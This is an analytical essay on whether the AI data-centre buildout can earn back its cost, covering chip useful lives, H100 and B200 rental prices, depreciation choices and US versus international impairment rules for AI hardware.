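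Not all of this funding is circular. If a pension fund buys shares in OpenAI and OpenAI uses the money to rent computing, the data centre owner receives new money from outside. But the pension fund is investing for a share of future profits, and it will stop if it no longer expects them. Gartner's $3.6 trillion should exclude rent paid with either circular or outside investment, so data centre owners can collect more than that for several years even if customers pay no more than Gartner expects.

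Gartner's method would miss investor funding that reaches AI developers through start-ups. If a start-up uses venture capital to buy AI models and sells its own product at a loss, its payments to the developer look like ordinary business spending, even though its customers may be covering only part of those payments.

Anthropic's customers could also cut their spending much faster than Anthropic could cut its rent, a mismatch that *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, by Kahn (2026), highlights. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic owed $69.8 billion under its commitments for the next 12 months alone. To pay that and keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, it would need about $120 billion from customers over the year, about 1.5 times its annualised revenue in October.

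## How long AI chips keep their value

However much money reaches data centre owners, they have to collect it while their chips can still earn it. People who argue about how long a chip "lasts" often mean different things, because a chip has at least four lifetimes:

- Its physical life ends when it breaks and isn't worth repairing.
- Its life as a leading training chip ends when AI developers prefer a newer chip for building their most advanced models.
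- Its economic life ends when keeping it running costs more than it can earn.
- Its accounting life is the useful life that its owner uses for depreciation.

The accounting life should match the economic life, but the owner has to guess it years in advance.

Breakdowns are probably the smallest threat to the value of AI chips. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If every fault had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of them a year, and at that rate more than half would still work after six years. Many such faults need only a restart or a repair, although old chips may fail more often than new ones.

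### Six years or three

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers. If it spreads that cost evenly over six years, its depreciation expense is $10 billion a year. Over three years, it is $20 billion. If the servers earn $25 billion a year before depreciation, the company reports a yearly profit of $15 billion on the six-year schedule and $5 billion on the three-year schedule, even though its machines, customers and cash are the same.

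The total charge is $60 billion either way, so the longer life only delays the cost. If the company buys another $60 billion of servers every year, the difference grows for three years and then disappears (figures in billions of dollars):

| Year | Depreciation with six-year lives | Depreciation with three-year lives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
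| 4 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A long useful life raises reported profit mainly while a company is increasing its purchases, as the hyperscalers are now doing. It also leaves more to write down later. If the servers turn out to be worthless after three years, a company that depreciates them over six years still has half their cost on its books, while one that depreciates them over three has already expensed all of it.

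### What the companies assume

*GPU Depreciation*, an unsigned online guide, collects changes in useful lives from company filings. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) The guide leaves out Oracle, whose figure below comes from its annual report.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
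| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in July 2022 |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some | Raised from 5 to 6 in 2024; cut back to 5 for some in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Raised from 5 in mid-2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in January 2023 |

Amazon depreciated its servers over three years until 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The big cloud companies moved to six years before they had bought most of their AI chips, so they based that figure largely on experience with ordinary servers.

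Amazon attributed its partial reversal to the "increased pace of technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning". It expected the shorter lives to reduce its 2025 operating profit by about $700 million. It had also just taken a $920 million charge for equipment it was retiring early. Meta, which like Amazon is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, drew the opposite conclusion about much the same technology and lengthened its servers' estimated lives at almost the same time. The change lowered its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. *GPU Depreciation* describes the change as applying only to servers that don't run AI, but Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that the company expected to use both its AI and non-AI servers for about five and a half years.

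Neoclouds also depreciate their chips over different periods. SiliconANGLE reports that Nebius uses four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six. On $10 billion of chips, Nebius would record $2.5 billion of depreciation a year and CoreWeave about $1.7 billion.

The argument over chips doesn't apply to everything in a data centre. Alphabet's mix of technical spending is 65% servers and networking equipment, with a six-year life, and 35% data centres, which are again assumed to last 20 years on average. With that mix, each $100 of spending must yield $20.50 a year after running costs to earn 12%, the same as if all of it had a life of just under eight years. Gartner's $3.6 trillion of revenue would be enough only if that single life were about 12 years, so the industry could earn less than 12% even if Alphabet's useful lives are all right. If the servers lasted only three years, the required yield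 would rise to almost $32.

### The case for a short life

Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that AI chips become obsolete in two or three years. He called boosting earnings by assuming longer useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. *GPU Depreciation* reports that he estimated technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle's earnings would be about 27% too high and Meta's about 21%. The companies publish the useful lives they assume, so anyone can redo the calculation with different ones. The disagreement is over how long the chips will stay useful.

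The best evidence for Burry's forecast is Nvidia's release schedule. Nvidia has released a new chip or a major upgrade about once a year since the H100 came out in 2022, starting with the H200, then the B200 (part of the Blackwell generation), the B300 and now Rubin. According to the newsletter *Burry was right about the chips*, Rubin is advertised as having five times Blackwell's performance at running AI models, at a tenth of the cost per token. The newsletter points out that an old chip can still be running without being economically competitive.

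*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains how an older chip would lose its value. Better chips do more work per watt, so the market price of that work falls. Once an H100's output sells for less than the cost of its electricity and cooling, the chip is worth almost nothing, even if its owner's accounts list it at a higher value.

DSHR's Blog (2025) recalls an estimate that Bitcoin mining machines stayed profitable for only 16 months, while miners' accounts depreciated them over five years. The risk of such a short life is probably somewhat smaller for AI chips. The Bitcoin network issues coins on a fixed schedule however many machines are mining, so each new machine takes income from the old ones. Customers can buy more AI as more chips arrive, although they may not buy enough to keep the older chips profitable.

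A shortage of power could lead owners to retire a chip much sooner than the cost of its electricity would. Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 kilowatts with B200s, so a megawatt can run about 780 H100s or 560 B200s. At rents from early September 2026, the H100s would bring in $22.5 million a year and the B200s $33 million. The B200s would cost $59,000 each, or about $33 million in total. An owner with no spare power could therefore replace H100s that were still profitable and earn 12% a year on the new chips from the extra $10.5 million in annual rent, provided the B200s kept earning those rents for a little over four years.

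Older buildings limit how often owners can do this. *GPU Depreciation* puts the power draw of a rack of H100s at 30 to 40 kilowatts and that of a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack at 120 to 140, and estimates that converting an old data centre can cost about as much as building a new one. This lowers the building's value but extends the life of the old chips inside, because better ones can't replace them there.

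### The case for a long life

Analysts at Bernstein, a Wall Street research firm, found in November 2025 that rents for old chips were well above the cash cost of running them, and concluded that six years was a reasonable life. A rough calculation supports the finding on rents. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.7 kilowatts, which costs 17 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In September 2026 it rented for $3.28 an hour. Staff, repairs and networking add to the cost, but the rent is still far above the level at which Princeton CITP expects a chip to become worthless.

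Old chips also move to easier work. SiliconANGLE describes a chip that spends its first two years training advanced models, the next two answering users' requests, and years five and six on work that can wait, such as analysing documents overnight. It still expects the big cloud companies to settle on five years instead of six, because new chips arrive so quickly. Many of the companies SiliconANGLE covers are its sponsors or clients, so its optimism warrants some caution.

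Some chips have lasted at least that long. Microsoft retired its cloud machines based on Nvidia's V100 in September 2025, after about seven and a half years. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, a neocloud executive says the company still has fully depreciated chips in its fleet, and that people who expected owners to throw chips out after five years were "completely wrong". The executive has an interest in saying so, but a chip that has outlived its depreciation schedule is better evidence than a forecast. However, Nvidia released new generations more slowly then, so the V100 and its contemporaries faced less competition from newer chips.

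Bernstein's finding shows that owners will keep old chips switched on, but not that the chips will earn back their price. *GPU Depreciation* puts the cost of renting out an H100, including its share of the building, at $1.50 to $1.80 an hour, and calculates that the owner needs about 90 cents an hour on top of that to recover the purchase price over six years. When rents fell to $2.13 an hour in 2025, the owner had only about 50 cents left after those costs. The owner still had good reason to keep the chip on, since the rent was more than ten times the electricity bill, but might have been wrong to buy it.

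### Rents since 2023

The H100 has the longest useful record of rental prices. The figures up to March 2026 come from *GPU Depreciation*. The August and September figures come from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, as reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

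| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $8.00–$11.00 | On demand |
| Early 2025 | $2.50–$3.50 | On demand |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.13–$2.85 | On demand |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
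| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised |

These measures don't form a single series, and the two October figures show how much they can differ in the same week. But it is clear enough that rents fell by about three-quarters in less than two years, much faster than six-year depreciation would suggest, and then rose when the chip was already three years old.

Burry's supporters didn't expect that rise. In December 2025 Princeton CITP proposed rents as a test of demand for older chips, reasoning that strong demand should be reflected in what providers could charge. The H100 did badly on that test in 2025 and much better in 2026.

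Evidence from contract renewals is mixed. CoreWeave reported in 2025 that it had renewed expiring H100 contracts at about 95% of the original price, according to *GPU Depreciation*. But in November 2026, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which cites a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SpaceX is offering those H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Even that discounted price is higher than the early September market rate of $4.56.

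Resale prices are less reliable, and the available figures end in 2025. *GPU Depreciation* reports that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, cost about $15,000 new and sold for $5,500 to $8,000 in 2025, or 37% to 53% of its original price. Six-year depreciation would have left 17% to 33% on the books. The H100, however, sold for less than its book value. A server with eight of them cost over $300,000 new and $150,000 to $180,000 used within about two years, when the accounts would still have shown at least two-thirds of the cost. Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* gives much lower prices for H100s over two years old, $7,000 to $12,000 each, against $25,000 to $40,000 new. These estimates differ too much to settle the argument. US export controls have also supported the price of used chips, because Chinese buyers have had trouble getting new ones.

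### Shortage and glut

The H100 recovered because companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips rented H100s instead, 정 reports. That is good for owners, but it is stronger evidence of how scarce the new chips were than of how long an old chip stays useful when customers have a choice.

Suppose a new chip does four times as much work as an old one and rents for $12 an hour. A customer who can get either should pay no more than $3 an hour for the old chip. If the old chip costs $1 an hour to run, its owner keeps $2. In a shortage, customers who can't get the new chip will pay more than $3 for the old one. In a glut, the new chip's rent might halve to $6. The old chip is then worth $1.50 an hour and its owner keeps 50 cents, so halving the rent cuts the owner's earnings by three-quarters.

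A surplus of chips would be especially bad for old ones if data centres stayed scarce, because owners would unplug them to make room for new chips waiting for power. Musk expects something close to this when he warns of stranded computing in unfinished data centres. If the surplus came from customers buying less AI, data centres would have room for all the chips, but owners would earn little from renting them out.

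The first signs of a glut appeared in November 2026. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis saw a "broader pricing cooldown". SpaceX cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and Ornn's index for the B300 fell 24% from its mid-October peak. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests that some developers had rented more than they could use. New US rules added to the supply by stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia.

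Musk replied that only deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Training a large model requires many chips working together, so a connected cluster may well hold its value better than the same chips in small batches.

By early December the market looked more like it had cooled after a steep climb than collapsed. Ornn put the price of renting a B200 at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. SemiAnalysis had it rising from $5.52 to $6.62. Most of these data come from neoclouds, because the hyperscalers do more of their business through long contracts.

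The climb in chip rents will be hard to sustain if the companies renting the chips keep cutting their own prices. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that growth in AI spending has slowed sharply, even though use has surged. These companies can pay higher rents while charging less only if they get much more work out of each chip. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with a large position in Anthropic, expects them to do so. He thinks AI will speed up its own development so much that a chip will rent for hundreds of dollars an hour, which would make even an H100 very valuable.

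In June, however, JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, Parekh notes. If those chips arrive and there is enough electricity to run them, the B200 may not benefit from the kind of shortage that supported the H100's value.

### Can owners recover their money in time?

In the release that Gibson reprinted, Sommer claims that most AI compute providers won't recover their investment before the current chips are "replaced". This is hard to test because "replaced" could mean either that Nvidia has started selling a better chip or that owners have retired the old ones. In the first case, owners have only a year or two, and few businesses recover the cost of equipment that fast. In the second, they may have five or six years.

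The H100 gives some idea of what happened to the last generation. Suppose a company installed one at the start of 2024 at a full cost of $40,000, rented it out for 85% of the hours at typical market rents, and paid $1.65 an hour in running costs throughout:

| Year | Approximate average rent per hour | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.50 | $19,100 |
| 2025 | $2.60 | $4,900 |
| 2026 | $2.70 | $5,600 |

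By the end of 2026, the company would have recovered about $30,000, with no return on its money. Blackwell chips would have been on the market for about two years by then. Sommer's claim would be right for this owner if "replaced" means overtaken, but the owner could still recover the chip's price by 2029 if rents held up. A company that had signed a three-year contract at early 2024 prices would have done far better.

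Someone who owns a B200 today is in a much stronger position. Ornn calculates that at $8.92 an hour, revenue covers the chip's purchase price in about nine months, which implies a price of roughly $59,000 if the chip is never idle. With 15% idle time and running costs of $1.80 an hour, recovery would take about 14 months. To earn 12%, the owner would need an average rent of about $4.70 an hour over four years, or about $4 over six. Both are so far below today's rent that the owner could withstand a big fall in rents, as long as it didn't come too soon.

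A company that installs the same chip after rents have fallen to $4 would need more than four years just to recover its $59,000. Nvidia could help by cutting its prices. *GPU Depreciation* cites an estimate that Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 is about 82%, which leaves room for a cut. But cheaper new chips would also push down the rents earned by everyone who had paid the old price.

If Gartner's forecast for the market is right, the whole buildout can't earn today's rents. Gartner expects customers to spend $66 billion on AI-optimised IaaS in 2027, which at $8.92 an hour would pay for only about a million B200s. Hyperscalers will keep much of that year's supply for their own products, and Gartner's category seems to leave out a lot of what AI developers rent. But even a market five times as large would support only five million chips at that price, and JPMorgan expects more than four times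 that many to ship in 2027 alone. Sommer is therefore probably wrong about providers already running B200s, but could well be right about those that install their chips in 2028, unless the rental market grows far faster than Gartner expects.

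## When a shortfall becomes a write-down

If a provider installs chips in 2028 and never earns 12% on them, accounting rules determine whether and when it must take a write-down, and those rules don't set a hurdle rate. Companies that report under American rules follow ASC 360 for buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. The equivalent under the international rules, which most other large economies use, is IAS 36. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave all report under the American rules, so ASC 360 probably covers most of the spending Gartner considers at risk.

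### The American test

The test has three steps, according to RSM's *Impairment Testing of Long-Lived Assets to Be Held and Used* (2024), a guide from an accounting firm:

1. The company looks for signs that it may not recover an asset's book value. If it sees none, it doesn't have to test the asset.
2. If it does see one, it adds up all the cash it expects from using the asset and eventually selling it, after running costs but before interest and usually before tax. It doesn't discount cash that will arrive later. If the total is higher than the book value, the asset isn't impaired.
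3. If the total is lower, the company cuts the book value to the asset's fair value, which is the price it would fetch in an orderly sale, and reports the difference as a loss.

The warning signs include a large fall in the asset's market price, continuing losses, and an owner expecting to dispose of the asset well before the end of its useful life. RSM adds cancelled orders and changes in technology. H100 rental prices fell by about three-quarters between 2023 and 2025, so many owners of those chips probably saw at least one of these signs.

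Suppose equipment with a book value of $100 will bring in $22 a year, after running costs, for five years. The total of $110 exceeds the book value, so the equipment passes the second step and its owner writes nothing down. But an investor who wants 12% a year should pay only $79 for that cash, and the return on the $100 is only about 3% a year. An asset that passes the second step isn't impaired even if its fair value is well below its book value, which RSM notes companies often misunderstand.

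Put more simply, the equipment passes the second step if it will make any operating profit in total over the rest of its life, leaving aside any resale value. This is because the company will charge the remaining book value as depreciation over the same years in which the cash arrives.

The test ignores interest, so a company with a lot of debt can lose money every quarter and still pass. CoreWeave's quarterly loss of $626 million, for example, is about one quarter's interest on $35.1 billion of debt at 7% a year.

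The test also relies on the company's own forecasts. RSM says these have to be reasonable compared with the company's budgets and what it tells lenders and its board, but they may include growth in prices and sales if the company has good grounds to expect it. The company can count only what its existing machines can produce. An executive who believes that demand for AI will grow by 40% a year can therefore use that belief in the test, at least until the machines reach capacity. Write-downs are thus likely to come late, after managers have changed their minds about demand.

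### The international test

Under *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets* (IFRS Foundation, 2026), a company compares an asset's book value with the higher of two amounts. One is what the company would get by selling the asset, after selling costs. The other is the asset's "value in use", the present value of the cash it is expected to bring in. At a discount rate of 12%, the equipment that brings in $22 a year has a value in use of $79. The owner would have to write off $21 unless it could sell the equipment for more than $79 after selling costs.

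The table shows the write-down on the same $100 of equipment at different levels of yearly cash, assuming that buyers also want 12%:

| Yearly cash for five years | Write-down under ASC 360 | Write-down under IAS 36 |
|---|---|---|
| $28 | None | None |
| $22 | None | $21 |
| $19 | $32 | $32 |

The equipment needs to generate about $27.70 a year to earn 12%, but only a little over $20 to pass the American test. Its annual cash flow can therefore fall about 28% short of Gartner's hurdle without causing a write-down. Below $20, the owner has to report the whole fall in value at once. At $19.99 a year, one cent below the threshold, the loss is $28. American rules thus tend to produce fewer but larger write-downs than international rules.

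The earlier server example understated the loss because it left out this step. That server had a book value of $60 and was expected to bring in another $45 in cash over three years, so it fails the American test. Its owner would then write it down to $36, the most a buyer who wanted a 12% annual return would pay. The loss would be $24 instead of $15.

IAS 36 doesn't prescribe the 12% rate, and a company that could justify 8% would value the $22 a year at $88 and write off only $12. IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* lists higher interest rates among the possible warning signs, along with a stock market value below the company's net assets. A fall in AI shares could therefore prompt tests at companies that follow the international rules, even if their machines were as busy as before.

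The two standards also differ on what happens if prices recover. Under IAS 36, the company reverses the write-down, up to the book value the asset would have had without it (goodwill is an exception). American companies can't reverse a write-down on equipment they are still using, according to Deloitte's *Impairments and Disposals of Long-Lived Assets and Discontinued Operations* (2021). An American company that wrote down H100s in late 2025, when rents were low, and kept using them couldn't have reversed the write-down the following September, when rents were much higher. American managers therefore have a reason to wait before deciding that a chip has permanently lost value.

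### When the cash comes early

The example above assumes the equipment earns the same amount every year, but chips usually earn most when new. Suppose the $100 of equipment brings in $40, then $30, $20, $12 and $8. The total is still $110, so the equipment passes the test when new. A year later its book value is $80, but only $70 of cash is still to come. If a warning sign led the owner to test it then, it would fail, and the owner would cut its book value to about $56.

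The owner may have predicted those earnings perfectly and still have to take the write-down, because spreading the chip's cost evenly over five years records too little expense in the years when the chip earns most.

Something similar may be true of the H100 installed at the start of 2024 for $40,000. Depreciated over six years, it would have a book value of $20,000 at the end of 2026. If rents stayed at their 2026 average, it would bring in about $16,800 over its last three years. Its owner would recover more than $40,000 in all, but the chip would fail the test unless the owner expected to sell it for at least $3,200 afterwards. Used A100s sold for more than that in 2025, about five years after their release, so the H100 might just pass.

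### Which machines count together

ASC 360 requires companies to test assets in the smallest group whose cash flows are largely independent of those from other assets, which is rarely a single chip. Choosing the group takes a lot of judgment, and the choice can determine whether there is a write-down.

Deloitte's *2.3 Grouping Long-Lived Assets Classified as Held and Used* gives two examples that help with data centres. In the first, which comes from the standard itself, a bus company has a contract with a city to run five routes. One route loses so much money that it will never earn back the cost of its buses. The company can't drop that route, so it tests all five together, and the profitable routes can offset the losses. In the second, a company makes deliveries with a fleet of interchangeable trucks. If it can't tell which cash came from which truck, it may test the fleet as a whole.

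A large cloud company resembles the truck owner in some ways, though Deloitte doesn't discuss cloud computing. It moves customers' work between machines, and many customers use AI chips, ordinary processors and storage together. Suppose its AI servers have a book value of $100 and will bring in $80 of cash, while its other servers have a book value of $100 and will bring in $200. The AI servers would fail if the company tested them separately. But if it tests all the servers together, it compares a book value of $200 with $280 of future cash and writes nothing down.

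A neocloud can also average a bad contract with a good one if its chips are interchangeable. But nearly all of its machines depend on the same rental market, so they are likely to lose value together, and it has no large storage or database business to make up the difference.

The hyperscalers' protection is limited because a company may use a bigger group only if it can't find largely independent cash flows at a lower level. Deloitte doesn't accept a shared finance department or payroll system as a sufficient reason. It also wouldn't expect a group to be larger than a reporting unit, which is no larger than one of the company's main business segments. Amazon reports AWS as a separate segment, so profits from its online shops shouldn't prevent a write-down at AWS.

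If a cloud company builds a data centre for one AI developer, which rents the whole site under a separate contract, the rent looks like an independent cash flow, so the company might have to test that site for impairment on its own. The big contracts that make up much of the cloud companies' backlog could therefore leave some of their newest sites less protected from write-downs than their ordinary cloud regions.

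Even so, AWS as a whole is far from failing the impairment test. It made an operating profit of $17.8 billion after depreciation in the third quarter of 2026. It would fail as a single group only if it expected its existing machines to lose money overall during their remaining lives.

### How much could fail by 2030

The size of Gartner's figure is hard to reconcile with these rules. Suppose again that AI providers' yearly spending rises steadily from $1.0 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, and that they buy everything in the middle of the year. The book value at the end of 2030 depends on how long the assets last:

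| Useful lives | Book value at the end of 2030 | $3.5 trillion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Six years for everything | $4.4 trillion | 79% |
| Four years for everything | $3.25 trillion | 108% |
| Six years for 65% of spending, 20 years for the rest | $5.1 trillion | 69% |
| Four years for 65% of spending, 20 years for the rest | $4.3 trillion | 82% |

The mixed cases divide spending between equipment and data centres in the same proportions as Alphabet's technical spending, and including the buildings greatly increases the remaining book value. In every case, $3.5 trillion would be more than half of that value, and it would exceed the full amount if all the assets had four-year lives.

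For $3.5 trillion of assets to fail the American impairment test, some of the hyperscalers' assets would have to fail too. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet account for up to 60% of this year's spending. If they kept that share and their assets passed, everyone else would own only about $2 trillion of the $5.1 trillion. So Gartner probably uses "exposed to impairment" for the assets of every owner whose return it expects to be too low, including owners unlikely to have to write anything down. It can hardly mean that all these assets are likely to fail an impairment test.

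Gartner's own revenue forecast puts the industry fairly close to the American threshold. On the most likely reading, data centre owners would collect about $1.3 trillion of AI revenue in 2030, and running costs of 30% would leave them about $0.9 trillion. Depreciation that year would be about $0.8 trillion, assuming six-year servers and 20-year buildings in the same proportions as Alphabet's. The owners would therefore make a small operating profit, a very poor return on equipment that had cost about $6 trillion. If those earnings continued and the whole industry were treated as a single group, it would still pass the American test, though it would fail if running costs were 50%.

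Some owners would fail while others passed easily. Gartner's near-certainty about write-downs is reasonable if it means that some owners would have to take them, but it is a much bolder claim if it applies to most of the $3.5 trillion.

The write-down would also be smaller than the book value of the equipment that failed the test. Equipment that only just fails, with three or four years of life left, loses about a fifth to a quarter of its book value if buyers want a 12% annual return. If all $3.5 trillion only just failed, the write-downs would total between $0.7 trillion and $0.9 trillion. If the owners expected to recover only half of the book value in cash, the write-downs would be a little over $2 trillion.

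### Higher charges instead of a write-down

A company can also shorten the estimated useful life of a disappointing chip. RSM says owners should consider this when an asset passes the test but its fair value has fallen below its book value. Under IAS 36, too, a warning sign may be a reason to review an asset's useful life, even if the company records no loss.

Suppose a company buys servers for $100 and plans to use them for six years, charging about $17 a year against profits. After two years, their book value is about $67. If the company then decides to retire them after two more years, the annual charge doubles to about $33. This lowers profits over those two years instead of causing one sudden loss.

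This works only if the servers earn enough in the time they have left. Planning to retire them early is itself a warning sign, and the company can then count only two more years of cash, plus any resale value. If the servers bring in $40 a year, the $80 total covers the $67, and the company takes only the higher charges. If they bring in $30 a year, the total is $60, and the company has to take a write-down.

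Amazon used both methods around the start of 2025, when it took a charge for equipment it was retiring early and shortened the estimated useful lives of some servers.

If companies depreciated everything over four years instead of six from the start, they would have charged about $1.2 trillion more in depreciation by the end of 2030. Much of the value that Gartner considers exposed would then have left the books without any write-down. Anyone who checks the forecast in 2030 by adding up write-downs will miss these losses.

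### The telecom and internet bust

The collapse of telecom and internet shares after 2000 led to some of the largest write-downs in history. But most of the money was goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately. The approximate figures for some of the biggest cases are:

| Company | When | Goodwill and similar assets | Mainly networks and equipment |
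|---|---|---|---|
| JDS Uniphase, a maker of fibre-optic parts | Financial year 2001 | $50 billion | Very little |
| AOL Time Warner | 2002 | $100 billion | Very little |
| Qwest, a telephone company | 2002 | $31 billion | $10.5 billion |
| WorldCom, a telephone company | Announced in 2003 | $45 billion | $35 billion |

Goodwill makes up more than four-fifths of the total. JDS Uniphase and AOL had bought other companies with their own shares when share prices were extremely high, so much of what they later wrote off had never been cash. The AI providers are spending cash, much of it borrowed, on machines and buildings, so a write-down of the same size would mean more cash had been wasted.

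The rules for goodwill are stricter too. Since 2002, American companies have had to compare it with fair value at least once a year, and they can't avoid a write-down by showing that undiscounted cash flows would cover its book value. About half of AOL Time Warner's write-downs came from adopting that rule. AI equipment is subject to the more lenient test, so the same fall in expected profits should lead to smaller and later write-downs.

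Qwest is the most useful comparison because it applied to its equipment the same kind of test that AI companies would use. In 2002 it divided its networks into groups and compared each group's book value with the undiscounted cash it expected that group to generate. Its traditional telephone network passed, but all the other groups failed, including its national fibre-optic network. Qwest therefore had to write down its new business even though its old one was profitable. A hyperscaler would be in the same position if its AI data centres generated cash separately from the rest of its cloud.

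The four companies wrote off roughly $45 billion of networks and equipment, though WorldCom's share of that is less reliable because its accounts were fraudulent. Even doubled for inflation, the total is less than 3% of $3.5 trillion. Equipment write-downs in the trillions would have no precedent in that bust, although the AI buildout is also far larger than those companies' networks were.

Chips also lose their book value much faster than fibre does. A telephone company that laid cable in 1999 still had most of the cost on its books in 2002. An AI company that depreciates its servers evenly over four years would have expensed three-quarters of their cost after three years, leaving much less to write down.

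### Write-downs so far

A few companies took large charges related to AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026, but none of the charges below was clearly a write-down of working AI chips that earned too little from customers.

The Chinese internet company Baidu recorded an impairment of 16.2 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) in the third quarter of 2025, equal to more than half of its revenue for the quarter. The charge was for older infrastructure that no longer met newer computing needs, according to GMT8 Press' *Baidu Swings the Ax*. iTiger's *Baidu Reports Q3 Net Loss of 11.2 Billion Yuan* reports that Baidu's finance chief said the write-down would help the company adapt its assets to high-end AI computing. Because AI had made the old machines less useful, the write-down is little evidence about demand for AI, but it shows how quickly a change in technology can leave computing equipment overvalued.

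IREN, which mines Bitcoin and has moved into AI computing, took a $638.8 million charge in its 2026 financial year. Most of that was for older mining equipment, according to Scott (2026) in *IREN (NASDAQ: IREN) Writedown Drags Applied Digital*.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank reported the biggest of these charges in November 2026. It lost 597.2 billion yen ($3.73 billion) on power equipment for AI data centres in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). Of that, 457 billion yen was advance payments it couldn't recover, and the rest came from contract changes and settlements. SoftBank had paid about 1.5 trillion yen towards the equipment by the end of September.

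SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reconsider whether it had bought the right things. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank had reserved far more turbines than it could use. This is closer to Gartner's warning, since SoftBank spent money on the AI buildout and will get nothing for some of it. But the loss came from a change of plan before the equipment was running, not from weak AI sales.

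The three charges total about $6.6 billion, less than 0.2% of $3.5 trillion. No write-down of AI chips in service at a hyperscaler or large neocloud seems to have made the news, though a small one could easily go unnoticed in a company's accounts. This offers little reassurance so far, because most of the equipment is new, chip rents rose for much of 2026, and the American test lets owners delay a write-down until they no longer expect to get their money back.

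## Whether spending will continue at the planned pace

Companies have yet to buy most of the equipment that Gartner thinks they may have to write down. If spending rises steadily, as assumed earlier, purchases from 2029 and 2030 make up almost 60% of the book value left at the end of 2030. This assumes Alphabet's mix of equipment depreciated over six years and buildings depreciated over 20. The biggest spenders have given some indication of their plans for 2027 but have said very little about the later years that matter most to the forecast.

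### Spending in 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). That is about three-quarters of what Gartner expects all AI providers to spend, although some of it is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's satellites. Most of the figures below come from Fitzgerald, and Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from Chittum.

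| Company | 2026 spending expected in January | 2026 spending expected in October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
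| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | Over $210 billion |

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. It may slightly overstate the trend, because companies brought forward some of their 2026 spending to avoid expected price rises, as IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) notes. Of the four companies, only Microsoft has lowered its forecast since July, cutting it by $5 billion because of late deliveries.

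Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald also quotes the word "accelerate", presumably from Microsoft or Meta, and thinks the four companies will probably spend a total of $1 trillion.

That would be an increase of about 37%, nearly twice the 20% on the steady path. If other AI providers grew at the same rate, total spending in 2027 would be about $1.4 trillion. To reach Gartner's $6 trillion for 2027–2030, yearly spending from 2028 to 2030 would have to average only about 13% more than in 2027. Gartner's condition could therefore hold even if growth nearly stopped after next year, but not if companies made deep and lasting cuts.

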